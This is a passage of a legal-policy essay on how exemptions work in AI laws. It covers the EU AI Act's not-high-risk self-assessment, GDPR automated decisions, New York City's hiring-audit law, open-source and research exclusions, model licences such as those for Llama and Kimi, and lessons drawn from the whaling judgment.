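Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which the legislature amended in 2026, originally made some exemptions depend on equivalent protection. It treated a bank as complying only if the bank's regulator examined it under AI rules at least as strict in substance as the Act's own. A firm with fewer than 50 employees could skip the risk programme and impact assessment, but not if it trained the system on its own data. A company that planned around the 2024 wording has to check each condition against the amended law.

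Both kinds of relief have a reasonable basis. Two regulators may demand different documents about the same system, which adds costs without protecting anyone further. Fixed costs are also harder on small firms. A $60,000 assessment would cost $1,500 per employee in a firm of 40 and $15 in a firm of 4,000. But a biased program does a rejected job applicant no less harm when the employer is small, and hundreds of small employers may buy the same program. It makes more sense to require the expensive assessment from the vendor and keep simple duties, such as notifying the applicant, for every employer.

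New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but only if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 instead applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train such models.

Revenue is easy to verify and shows which companies can afford a compliance department. But it is a poor measure of danger, because a well-funded laboratory with little revenue could train a model as powerful as its larger rivals' and remain below the threshold. The computing test measured something closer to the activity that worried the legislature, although it would miss more models as training needed less computing.

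The 2025 version also exempted accredited universities, but only "to the extent" that they were doing academic research. Under that wording, a university that trained a model for a commercial partner could not have claimed the exemption just because it was accredited.

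## Judging a provider's claim that its system is not high-risk

Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets a provider assess its own system and declare it not high-risk, even if it is on the Annex III list. This claim is harder for outsiders to check than whether a university is accredited or a developer earns more than $500 million a year, because it depends on the provider's own view of how its product affects other people's decisions. Once the high-risk duties start in December 2027, a correct claim will exempt the provider from them, along with the employers and agencies that use the system. This exception does not cover AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which are high-risk under a different paragraph.

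### Four conditions and a bar on profiling

A provider must show that its system meets at least one of four conditions. The examples in the table come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026.

| Condition | Example that qualifies | Example that does not |
|---|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" |
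| It improves the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed assessment without proper human review | Auditing anonymised hiring decisions for bias | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
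| It performs a preparatory task for an assessment | Showing a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions | Recommending how to decide a particular claim |

Article 6(3) opens with a more general requirement that the system pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The Commission uses this requirement to interpret the conditions, rather than as a second test that a provider must pass after meeting one of them. A system that meets a condition needs no separate risk assessment, but a system that materially influences a decision cannot meet any of them. A provider therefore cannot call a ranking "preparatory" just because a person decides later.

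This reading helps vendors of clerical software that could still do some harm. The Commission exempts a tool that schedules job interviews and records requests for a sign-language interpreter. An applicant could miss out on the job if the tool lost such a request, but scheduling is still a narrow procedural task.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Merely grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. The rule protects everyone whose data the system evaluates, not only the person facing the decision. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool looks for inconsistent hiring decisions and also evaluates the recruiters who made them. The third condition might cover the search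 for inconsistencies, but profiling the recruiters makes the whole system high-risk.

The bar has no threshold of seriousness. The interview scheduler stays exempt if applicants state when they are free. If it predicted their preferred times from their past behaviour, it would be evaluating their personal preferences and, on the wording, would become high-risk. That seems excessive for a scheduling tool, but a threshold would let every vendor of a scoring tool argue that its product fell below it, and most of the valuable products in recruitment and lending score people.

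### How narrowly the Commission reads the exit

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by February 2026, so even the draft was late. Comments on it were due by 23 July, according to the European Commission's help-desk page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by a software vendor, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of the year. No final version is known as of early December, and Uuk (2026) did not mention one when reporting on the November meetings of two of the Act's advisory bodies in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The examples may therefore still change.

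The Commission reads the four conditions narrowly because, as in *Ryneš*, they create an exception to rules protecting fundamental rights. It is strictest about the second condition, on improving finished work, saying that an improvement should not change the rights or the legal or economic position of the people affected. Yet it also approves of software that flags errors in finished work. Flagging an error in a benefits decision is useful only if someone then corrects it, which changes what the claimant receives. The two statements are consistent only if an official, not the software, reconsiders the decision. If the final version keeps the strict sentence without explaining this, vendors may stop offering error checks that would mostly help claimants.

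The third condition allows more. Software may compare a teacher's grades with that teacher's earlier grading, and a grade may change as a result. But the teacher must have finished grading first, and a person must then properly review the discrepancy. The Commission expects the reviewer to consider what the original assessor considered, along with the software's result. The software must also explain the discrepancy, because the reviewer cannot assess a flag without knowing the reason for it.

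A vendor might try to pass the test by dividing its product into parts. For example, one AI agent extracts skills from CVs, a second compares them with the job description, and a third drafts the invitations to interview. Taken alone, the first and third agents appear to do only clerical work. The European Commission would assess all three as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. A part keeps its own exemption only if it is separable and does not contribute to the decision.

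That rule works well against a single vendor. It is harder to apply when an employer buys the three agents from three firms and connects them itself, because no vendor has sold the combined system. The employer would then probably be that system's provider, and may not know it has a provider's duties.

### Terms of service against the sales page

The classification depends on the system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines by everything the provider says about the product, including its advertising. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by banning use for hiring in its terms of service if its website shows a recruiter using the product to find the best applicant. The European Commission requires any limit on use to be clear, concrete and consistent across all materials.

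If a provider presents a general office assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses such as hiring, the Commission treats those uses as intended, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. A provider could object that this reading blurs the Act's distinction between a system's intended purpose and its foreseeable misuse. The objection is fair where the provider never mentioned hiring. But a firm that advertises an assistant for "every task in your business" has in effect included hiring, and can easily exclude it.

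When a provider sincerely excludes high-risk uses, responsibility for them shifts to the customer. An employer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on a provider's duties. The original provider must normally then hand over documentation and give technical help. Under the 2026 amendments by the European Parliament and Council, it has to do neither if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A small firm that asks its AI office assistant to rank 50 job applicants could therefore have a provider's duties without the documents it needs to fulfil them.

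### The dispute over registration

In its written assessment, the provider must state the system's intended purpose and explain why that purpose is on the Annex III list. The provider must also state which condition for the exception applies and why, and explain why the system does no profiling.

In 2023, the European Parliament wanted a stricter procedure, in which a provider would notify a national authority and the authority would have three months to object. The final Act left the decision to the provider and relied on registration in an EU database to make it visible.

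In November 2025 the Commission proposed to drop registration for systems that providers judge not to be high-risk. It argued that these systems posed no significant risk, so registering them was a disproportionate burden, and that authorities could still ask for the written assessment. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor replied in January 2026 that the change would weaken accountability and tempt providers to claim the exemption when they were not entitled to it.

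The cost argument against registration is weak for a firm with one product, because the firm must pay for the assessment anyway and copying its conclusions into a form adds little expense. The argument is stronger for a company that sells dozens of small tools and must keep every entry up to date. But it depends on the provider's claim being right, which is what an authority would want to check. An authority can request an assessment only from a provider it knows about, and without a register it would have to learn of the system from a complaint, a competitor or an advertisement. The register also helps customers, since the Commission encourages them to look up a product's exemption before they buy it.

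The law firm Lewis Silkin reported in July 2026 that the attempt to drop registration had failed. In a recital to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the legislature called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but agreed to simplify it by deleting two items from the form. These were a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and the list of member states where the system is available.

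An entry will still name the provider, the product, its purpose and the condition the provider relies on, but not the reasons. A reader will learn that a firm considers its recruitment tool a "narrow procedural task" but will have to guess why. A Portuguese inspector will not be able to tell from the entries which products are on sale in Portugal. The summary of reasons was probably the most useful line on the form, since a weak reason is easier to notice than a wrongly ticked box, and a provider could have copied it from the assessment in minutes. Entries for police and migration systems go into a part of the database that the public cannot see.

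Registration also misses vendors that decide their product is not on the Annex III list, since they make no entry. An honest vendor that says its product is for recruitment and claims an exemption appears on a list that inspectors can read, while a less careful competitor that calls the same product "document management" does not.

### When someone else's score is the decision

The European Commission gives little weight to the argument, which many providers will make, that a person always makes the final decision. Human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so it cannot take the system off the Annex III list. It can help show that the system's task is narrow or preparatory, but a provider cannot obtain the exemption by adding a human sign-off. The Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

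Data-protection law has dealt with the same defence for longer. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Because of the word "solely", a company can try to avoid the restriction by putting a person at the end of the process.

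SCHUFA, a private German company, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score, and SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

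In *SCHUFA* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The CJEU reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, there would be a gap in the applicant's protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the company that could explain it would not have to under the rules on automated decisions.

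The Court gave no figure for "strongly". A lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low score clearly qualifies, but one that also checks income, savings and the purpose of the loan may not. The European data-protection authorities had already said, in guidelines adopted in 2018, that oversight must be more than a token gesture and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome.

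An inspector can use the records to test whether human review is a formality. Suppose a bank's staff review 1,000 of the software's recommendations and depart from four. The staff may be approving recommendations without checking them properly, or the software may be right. If the average review took 20 seconds and the staff could see only the score, the review was very probably a formality. If they saw the whole file and spent ten minutes on it, the low number of departures is much weaker evidence of that.

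The GDPR test of human involvement applied in *SCHUFA* depends on how the bank actually used the score, while the test in Article 6(3) of the AI Act depends on what the provider intended before the sale. A provider may therefore claim the exception in good faith, expecting recruiters to read every file, even though busy recruiters may not do so.

### New York employers who judged for themselves

New York City has enforced a law on hiring software since July 2023. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has checked it within the past year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must post a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

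The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. The city's rules limit this to cases where an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people reached. The law therefore applies if a score counts for 40% and an interview and a written test for 30% each, but not if all three count equally, even though the score still decides between two candidates who did equally well on the interview and the test.

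Employers apply this definition to themselves. One that decides it is not covered has to tell nobody and record nothing.

*Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. The researchers did not conclude that the other 373 were breaking the law, because an employer with no visible audit may not use automated hiring software, may use it as one factor among several, or may have posted the audit where the students did not find it. The compliance rate for audits would be 45% if only 40 of the employers used tools covered by the law, and 6% if 300 did. Nobody outside the companies knows which figure is closer, and this was the researchers' main complaint about the law.

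The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. So few complaints are unsurprising, because applicants seldom know that software rejected them, and an employer that considers itself outside the law does not have to say so. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They could not say that all of these were breaches, but the difference suggests that the department did not check very thoroughly.

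The three laws turn on similar questions, but they leave an inspector with very different evidence.

| | AI Act, Article 6(3) | GDPR, Article 22 | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides | The task the provider intends | How strongly the user relies on the output | The weight the employer gives the output |
| Who judges first | The provider | The companies that make and use the score | The employer |
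| Record of a "not covered" conclusion | A written assessment and a database entry | No specific record | None |

New York's definition has an advantage for employers, because it depends on what they do with a tool and exempts those who barely use it. The city could have kept that definition and still required a one-line statement from employers who use hiring software and consider themselves exempt. An inspector could then have learned something from a missing statement. Inspectors will be able to learn something from a missing entry in the AI Act's database, because providers must register any product they openly sell for recruitment, whether or not it is exempt.

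### A CV tool that sorts, summarises and ranks

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for a job in its warehouse office and buys a tool that files the CVs, summarises each one, and then ranks the applicants.

The filing step extracts names, dates and qualifications, puts degrees into standard categories and detects duplicates. The Commission exempts a very similar system, which organises the information in CVs into a database for recruiters to search. It calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the condition for preparatory tasks. This mistake is harmless because both conditions can apply to work done before an assessment. The Commission's overview page may worry a vendor more, because it lists "CV-sorting software for recruitment" among high-risk uses. That listing is consistent with the exemption if "sorting" means sorting candidates by merit rather than sorting documents by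 type.

A recruiter who searches a database for every CV that mentions a forklift licence is only retrieving files. But the Commission treats a tool as high-risk if it searches CVs and professional websites against a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist, even though the recruiter chose the criteria. The more the database determines who counts as a match, the more it resembles that tool.

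Whether the exemption covers the summaries depends on how the tool writes them. If it copies the same fields for everyone, such as the last three jobs, degrees and languages, it only changes how the data look, and the exemption still applies. If it writes five lines tailored to the vacancy, such as "solid logistics background, but short stays with three employers", the exemption is lost even before the tool ranks anyone. The Commission does not accept selecting the facts useful for a particular job as a narrow procedural task. The task is not preparatory either, because the summary assesses a particular applicant. Implying that she may not stay also evaluates her reliability, which is profiling.

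A neutral prose summary lies between the two. It may contain no judgement but still leave out a career break or a year of voluntary work. A recruiter with 400 applications will not often open the full CV, even if it is one click away. The vendor could test whether the summaries affect decisions by giving one group of recruiters the full CVs and another group only the summaries. If both groups invite much the same people, the vendor has good evidence for its claim. If the summaries change who gets an interview, they materially influence the decision, even if their wording is neutral.

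The ranking is clearly high-risk. If the recruiter reads only the top 20 applications, the software has in effect rejected the other 380 applicants without any human considering them, however carefully she chooses among the 20. The Commission treats the ranking tool in its own example as high-risk even though recruiters may override the order.

Because the vendor sells all three steps as one product, the filing loses its exemption too. The vendor could keep that exemption by selling the filing separately to employers who do their own reading, but not by giving each step its own name and price while the third still uses the first step's output. The vendor must also reassess the product before each update, since a programmer may need only an afternoon to add tailored summaries to a filing tool, and that would make the product high-risk.

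Software that only files applications into folders can still lead to automated rejections. If the recruiter opens only the folder of applicants with a master's degree, the employer has let the software's categories reject everyone else. The vendor's claim that its system is not high-risk under the AI Act remains sound if the vendor never intended or promoted this use. But Article 22 of the GDPR may apply to the employer, and in New York the employer would probably need an audit.

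## Judging open-source and research claims

A developer whose system clearly evaluates people may still claim relief from the AI Act on the grounds that it gives the software away or built it for research. The legislature wanted to encourage both activities. But calling a system open-source or a project research does not settle the claim, because a firm can publish a model under a licence that shuts out its competitors, or describe a product launch as a study.

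### Two open-source exceptions

Article 2(12) of the AI Act excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, fall under one of the bans or have transparency duties. Other systems have few duties under the Act anyway, so the exclusion frees developers from much less than its wording suggests. Even if the vendor of the packing-line camera published all its code, the ban on inferring emotions at work would still apply.

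Articles 53(2) and 54(6) deal with general-purpose models, and they do remove real duties.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Qualifying open model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the provider is outside it | Yes | No | Yes |
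| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain the pattern. Open models help research and economic growth, and a developer that publishes the weights and architecture has already disclosed much of what the documentation would contain. But the weights reveal little about the training data, so the two duties that concern data still apply. The copyright policy must also respect rights holders' opt-outs from data mining.

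Neither reason for the relief makes a dangerous model safer. The Act's recitals add that safeguards may be harder to apply after an open release, since the developer can't recall copies that others have downloaded. A provider of a model with systemic risk therefore gets no relief for openness, and must notify the Commission even while still developing the model, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

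### What 10^23 and 10^25 mean

The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a large amount of data takes roughly that many operations. The figure is only an indication. A model that took 10^24 operations to train but can only play chess or transcribe speech is not general-purpose, so its developer needs no exemption from the duties for general-purpose models.

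The provider can contest the Act's presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate a model below that line.

A common estimate of training compute multiplies the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of one) by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, uses 32 billion parameters per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That makes about 3 × 10^24 operations, well over the first threshold and under the second.

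The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 in October 2026. KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists 49 billion active parameters for the model. At that size, training on about 34 trillion tokens would take 10^25 operations, the threshold above which the model's licence makes no difference. Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia chips, which would reach the threshold in about 76 days if each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. An outsider who knows neither the number of tokens nor the length of the training run can't tell which side of the threshold the model is on.

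A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the original training compute. Its duties then cover only what it changed, except that if the original model poses systemic risk, the adapted version counts as posing it too. The European Commission acknowledges that few companies currently adapt models on that scale.

### The test for an open model

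Only the Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose models, and it will follow the interpretation in its guidelines. For a model without systemic risk, the test has three steps.

1. **The licence** must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. It may require users to credit the developer or to share their versions on the same terms. The developer may verify who its users are, but not unfairly exclude people, for example by country of origin.
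2. **The developer must not charge for the model**, directly or indirectly. It fails this step if it offers the model free to academics but charges businesses, requires users to buy support, or makes the model available only on its own website with advertisements. Collecting personal data in return for access counts as payment too, unless the data serves only to keep the model secure. Optional paid services are acceptable.
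3. **The weights, the architecture and information on use** must be public. The last of these includes the model's capabilities and limitations and what a firm needs to build it into a product.

The guidelines are slightly inconsistent about restrictions on use. One paragraph allows only credit and sharing terms, while a later one also permits safety restrictions that are proportionate and don't single out particular users. A developer could probably forbid using its model to design weapons, because the later paragraph is more specific. A general clause against "harmful" uses, which the developer interprets as it likes, would be much harder to defend.

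### Reading six licences

Under Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3.1, any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needs a separate agreement, which Meta may refuse. Very few companies are that large, and one that grows past the limit later is unaffected. The European Commission nevertheless gives user thresholds as an example of what disqualifies a licence. Some later Llama models are further from qualifying because Meta's terms withhold the rights to the image-reading versions from people and companies based in the EU.

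Moonshot's licences have become stricter. K2's licence required very large commercial users to display the name "Kimi K2" in their products. The Commission accepts a duty to give credit but objects to restrictions that depend on scale, so it is unclear whether K2 qualifies for the open-source exception. Moonshot would have the better argument that it does, since users of any size could still use the model without permission or payment.

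The July 2026 licence for Kimi K3 goes further. A new clause, quoted by Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, covers companies that run a "Model as a Service" business (selling access to models) if they and their affiliates together take in more than $20 million over 12 months. Such a company "must enter into a separate agreement with Moonshot AI" before any commercial use. The clause fails the first step of the test because it requires a separate licence for a particular business, and it probably fails the second too. Moonshot has talked with companies including Microsoft about taking up to 30% of hosting revenue, according to *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网.

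K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has its own custom licence, as shown on Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. A company that wants to host the model has to read that licence and can't rely on K3's terms. KIberblick describes Mistral Large 4's licence as an adapted MIT licence, more generous than many had feared, under which the model is free until the user sells hosting.

| Model | Main condition | Does the licence pass? |
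|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Separate agreement above 700 million monthly users | No |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | MIT, another standard permissive licence | Yes |
| Kimi K2 | Large users must display the model's name | Arguable |
| Kimi K3 | Separate agreement for large hosting businesses | No |
| Mistral Large 4 | Free until the user sells hosting | Very probably not |

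A "yes" in the table is not enough for an exemption. DeepSeek must still publish the information on architecture and use, and it doesn't qualify if V4-Pro poses systemic risk. Its paid service doesn't count against it, because anyone can run the same weights elsewhere. 虎嗅网 reports that DeepSeek raised its peak prices by 350% but kept the MIT licence.

A company may advertise an "open-source family" when only some of its models are open source, so the claim must be checked for each model. For example, Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen model is released under Apache 2.0, but the license for its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, has a revenue limit.

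### Open-washing

Open-washing means presenting a model as open while withholding things that an open release would normally include. The best-known measurement of it is *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), in which Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse assessed more than 45 models that their developers called open, on 14 points such as code, training data, documentation and licence. Many were "open weight" at best, because the developers had published the finished model but not the data or code needed to study how it was made. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also warned that the AI Act would reward open-washing if regulators looked only at the licence.

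Newer measurements suggest that disclosure has got worse. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues analysed downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found that open-weight models had overtaken fully open-source ones for the first time that year. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led survey of large developers, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The survey had changed its criteria, and it covers closed developers too, so the fall is only rough evidence about open models. IBM, which publishes the weights of its Granite models, scored 95, so developers can evidently release a model openly and also explain how they made it.

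Some developers now label their models more accurately. Willison credits Moonshot with consistently calling K3 "open weight" rather than "open source", and Mistral uses the same term for Large 4. A model labelled "open weight" does not necessarily qualify for the exemption, although journalists and customers often treat the two terms as equivalent.

The Commission's guidelines address part of the 2024 warning because they set conditions on payment and public information as well as the licence. But a developer can qualify for the exemption without publishing its training data or training code, so a model can be exempt even though researchers who study openness would call it open-washed. The required summary of the training data provides some of the missing information, but not enough for anyone to reproduce a model.

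### The case for open release

Defenders of open release argue that access to the weights lets researchers examine a model directly, without the developer's permission, and repeat each other's experiments on a version that won't change. A hospital can run the model on its own computers and keep patient records on site. Small firms can build products without depending on one supplier's prices, and customers can keep using a model after its developer stops supporting it.

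Defenders of open models argue that regulators should count only the harm that an open model adds to what people could already do with search engines and closed models. This argument is sound for ordinary models but weaker for the most capable ones, because a user can remove an open model's safety training and the developer can't then cut that user off. The AI Act broadly follows this division, giving open models relief only below the systemic-risk line.

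A developer could also defend the revenue clauses. Training a model is expensive, and hosting companies can sell access to it without having paid for the training. On the day the K3 weights came out, seven providers on the marketplace OpenRouter were selling access, most of them at Moonshot's own price. K3's clause exempts small companies. A start-up that earns $19 million a year entirely from selling access to models owes nothing, while a cloud company with $10 billion in revenue needs an agreement before it sells any. SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of such access, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025. If a clause like this keeps a developer publishing its weights, the public may be better off with it.

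The Commission's reasoning partly supports that argument. One of its two grounds for the exemption is transparency, which a revenue clause doesn't reduce, because everyone can still see the same weights and architecture. The other ground, wide use and further development, favours excluding K3. The strict reading is still tolerable because it adds so little work for developers. Mistral, for example, would have to write two sets of documentation, much of which its business customers will want anyway. If its model poses systemic risk, Mistral must write that documentation under any licence.

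### "Sole purpose"

The Act has two separate exclusions for research. Article 2(6) covers systems and models, together with their output, that are developed and put into service specifically for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It applies for as long as that remains their only purpose. Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development only until a product goes on the market or into service, and it never covers testing in real-world conditions.

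A company laboratory can rely on Article 2(6), because the exclusion depends on the purpose of the work, not on who pays for it. Commentators have accepted that a unit such as Google Health might qualify in some circumstances. But research must be the sole purpose, and a recital places research aimed at a product under Article 2(8) instead. If a bank's research team builds a model to study how people fall into debt and the lending department starts consulting it, the model has a second purpose and the bank can no longer rely on either exclusion, even if the study continues.

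Critics of the exclusions fear that firms will describe ordinary product development as science. In *Position*, Wernick and Meding (2026, first circulated in 2025) worry more about honest researchers. They point out that Article 2(6) mentions putting a system into service but not placing it on the market, and that a developer can place something on the market without charging for it. Machine-learning conferences encourage researchers to upload their models and code to public sites, and a researcher who does so may lose the exclusion. If the model was a high-risk system or a general-purpose model, the researcher's university could owe the same duties as a large company.

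The main objection is that the Act defines supply on the market as supply "in the course of a commercial activity", which hardly describes a doctoral student uploading weights with a paper. Wernick and Meding reply that "commercial" must be read broadly to include professional activity, because the Act protects fundamental rights and also regulates public bodies. They argue that a narrower reading would leave those bodies outside the Act. This reply is not very convincing, because a public body that builds a system for its own use puts it into service, and the definition of that term does not require commercial activity. The Act can therefore cover public bodies without a broad reading of "commercial".

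According to a footnote in the Commission's guidelines, however, the Commission disregarded several smaller models when it set the threshold of 10^23 operations, because academic groups or research non-profits had trained them purely for research. It considered them unrepresentative of models that "should be in scope". This suggests that the Commission does not want to treat universities as providers, though it does not guarantee them immunity.

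A university that occasionally publishes a model faces fairly low risk. Wernick and Meding think regulators are unlikely to prioritise research organisations for enforcement. They expect harm to come instead from cautious university lawyers who advise against publishing. The risk is greater, and more justified, for a company laboratory whose regular releases attract customers to the company's paid products.

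Researchers have some ways to protect themselves, but these can conflict. The duties for high-risk uses apply to systems, so a team can publish the weights alone, without a demonstration website that might turn them into a system. It can also support its research claim by stating that the model is for research only. But the Commission doesn't regard a research-only licence as open-source, so a team that adds this restriction to a general-purpose model gives up the open-source exemption, which it would need if its research claim failed.

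The Commission planned guidance on both exclusions for 2026. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* mentions requests for clarity on pre-clinical research in particular. No such guidance is known as of early December.

### From study to product

Most projects pass through several stages. Suppose a university hospital and a software company develop a system that decides which emergency patients a doctor should see first, a use listed in Annex III.

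| Stage | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Training and testing on old records | Outside the Act |
| Trial on patients as they arrive | The rules on real-world testing apply, including a testing plan |
| The university publishes the weights with a paper | Probably still outside, but disputed |
| The company sells the system to other hospitals | High-risk duties, once these apply |

From the first stage, the company should document where the training records came from and how it checked them for bias. It will need this documentation at the last stage, and it may be unable to reconstruct it three years later from the files of a researcher who has left.

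The records also raise a data protection problem. Under the GDPR, reusing personal data for scientific research is presumed compatible with the purpose for which it was first collected, but moving research data into a commercial product is not. Patients who agreed to a study of waiting times did not agree to help build software for sale, so the company would need its own legal basis for using their data.

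Copyright law has been more generous. LAION, a German non-profit, published a list of links to almost six billion captioned images, which companies then used to train commercial image generators. Robert Kneschke, a photographer, sued because LAION had copied one of his pictures to check its caption. In 2024 a Hamburg court held that the exception for scientific research covered the copying, since LAION gave the list away and researchers could use it. Commercial use by others did not change that. LAION would have lost the exception if a company had controlled LAION and had preferential access to its results, but Kneschke could not prove this. An appeal court dismissed his appeal in December 2025.

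The arrangement lets companies benefit from an exception written for scientists. It is less useful for avoiding the AI Act's obligations, because a company that sells a general-purpose model is a provider no matter who assembled the data, and must have its own copyright policy.

### What the whaling judgment tested

Applying the "sole purpose" test requires some way to tell whether an activity is really research or only labelled as research. The International Court of Justice faced the same problem in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (March 2014). A 1946 treaty lets governments license the killing of whales "for purposes of scientific research", and an international moratorium has banned commercial whaling since the 1980s. Japan licensed a programme called JARPA II, which began in 2005 with annual targets of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. The meat was sold, and Australia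 argued that the programme was commercial whaling in disguise.

The court asked whether the programme involved research, and then whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated scientific objectives. Japan passed the first part because the programme collected data systematically, but failed the second by 12 votes to 4. The court declined to read the exception either narrowly or broadly. It also did not ask what Japanese officials wanted, holding that a government's purpose does not depend on the intentions of individual officials and that a programme may have several aims.

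The judges compared the programme with its own plans. Japan had roughly doubled the minke target from the previous programme, although the two had much the same objectives. It had not seriously studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing. The samples of fin and humpback whales were too small to produce the results Japan promised. The whalers took far fewer animals than the target and no humpbacks, yet Japan maintained that the research was on course, which suggested that the research had never needed the target. The programme also had no end date. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine animals and did not address the programme's objectives.

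The sale of meat did not decide the case. The treaty required whalers to process the whales they killed, and the court accepted that a government may sell the products to fund research. Sales would count against Japan only if it killed more whales than the research could justify.

This method suits an inspector because it relies on documents that a real study produces anyway. Suppose a vendor gives 300 employers free interview-scoring software and calls this a study of whether the scores predict job performance. In a year, the employers use it on 200,000 applicants and reject people because of their scores. If a statistician needs records of only 2,000 hires to answer the question, the scale has little to do with the research. The design is also poor, because nobody can learn how the rejected applicants would have performed. If the study also has no end date or plan to publish, it is equivalent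 to JARPA II.

A university psychologist could study the same question with four employers. She hides the scores from the recruiters, compares the scores with the job performance of the 2,000 people hired, and ends the study after 18 months. Each of these choices helps answer the question, so her research claim is strong even if the results are disappointing. Honest research often fails, so an inspector should give little weight to a lack of published papers in the first year or two.

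Japan soon exploited a weakness in this method. In 2015 it started a new programme with a target of 333 minke whales and a scientific plan that responded to the court's criticisms, and it withdrew its consent to further cases of this kind. A firm with good advisers can likewise produce a protocol, an end date and a modest sample. The AI Act's exception is harder to satisfy than the whaling treaty's because it requires research to be the "sole" purpose, a word the treaty did not contain. A vendor that sells the scores to employers during its study has a second purpose, however well designed the research is.

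## Drafting an exception and testing it for loopholes

Many disputes over exceptions, like those over the word "sole", arise from a choice the drafter made or forgot to make. The table lists the main choices in the order a drafter faces them.

| Choice | What it prevents | What it costs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt an activity, not an organisation | An exempt body using its status for unrelated work | Someone must find out what each use was for | Health-care exclusion in Illinois |
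| Closed list, not an open standard | Claims the legislature never considered | Useful cases that nobody foresaw stay forbidden | US lie detector law |
| Defined terms | Relabelling, such as calling morale "safety" | Disputes move to the edges of the definition | "Safety component" in the AI Act |
| Necessity test | Intrusive tools where a guard rail would do | Evidence, time and expert advice | Using sensitive data to correct bias |
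| Approval before use | Firms and police judging their own claims | Delay, and staff to examine requests | Live face recognition |
| Burden of proof on the claimant | Claims with no records behind them | An honest firm with poor records loses | US overtime exemptions |
| Deletion of data and exclusion of evidence after misuse | Profiting from the misuse | True and useful evidence may be lost | Live face recognition without approval |
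| Anti-circumvention clause | Arrangements that fit the words and defeat the purpose | Less certainty for everyone near the line | EU company tax |
| Expiry date | An outdated exception surviving by inertia | Repeated political fights, and gaps if they fail | Section 702 surveillance in the US |

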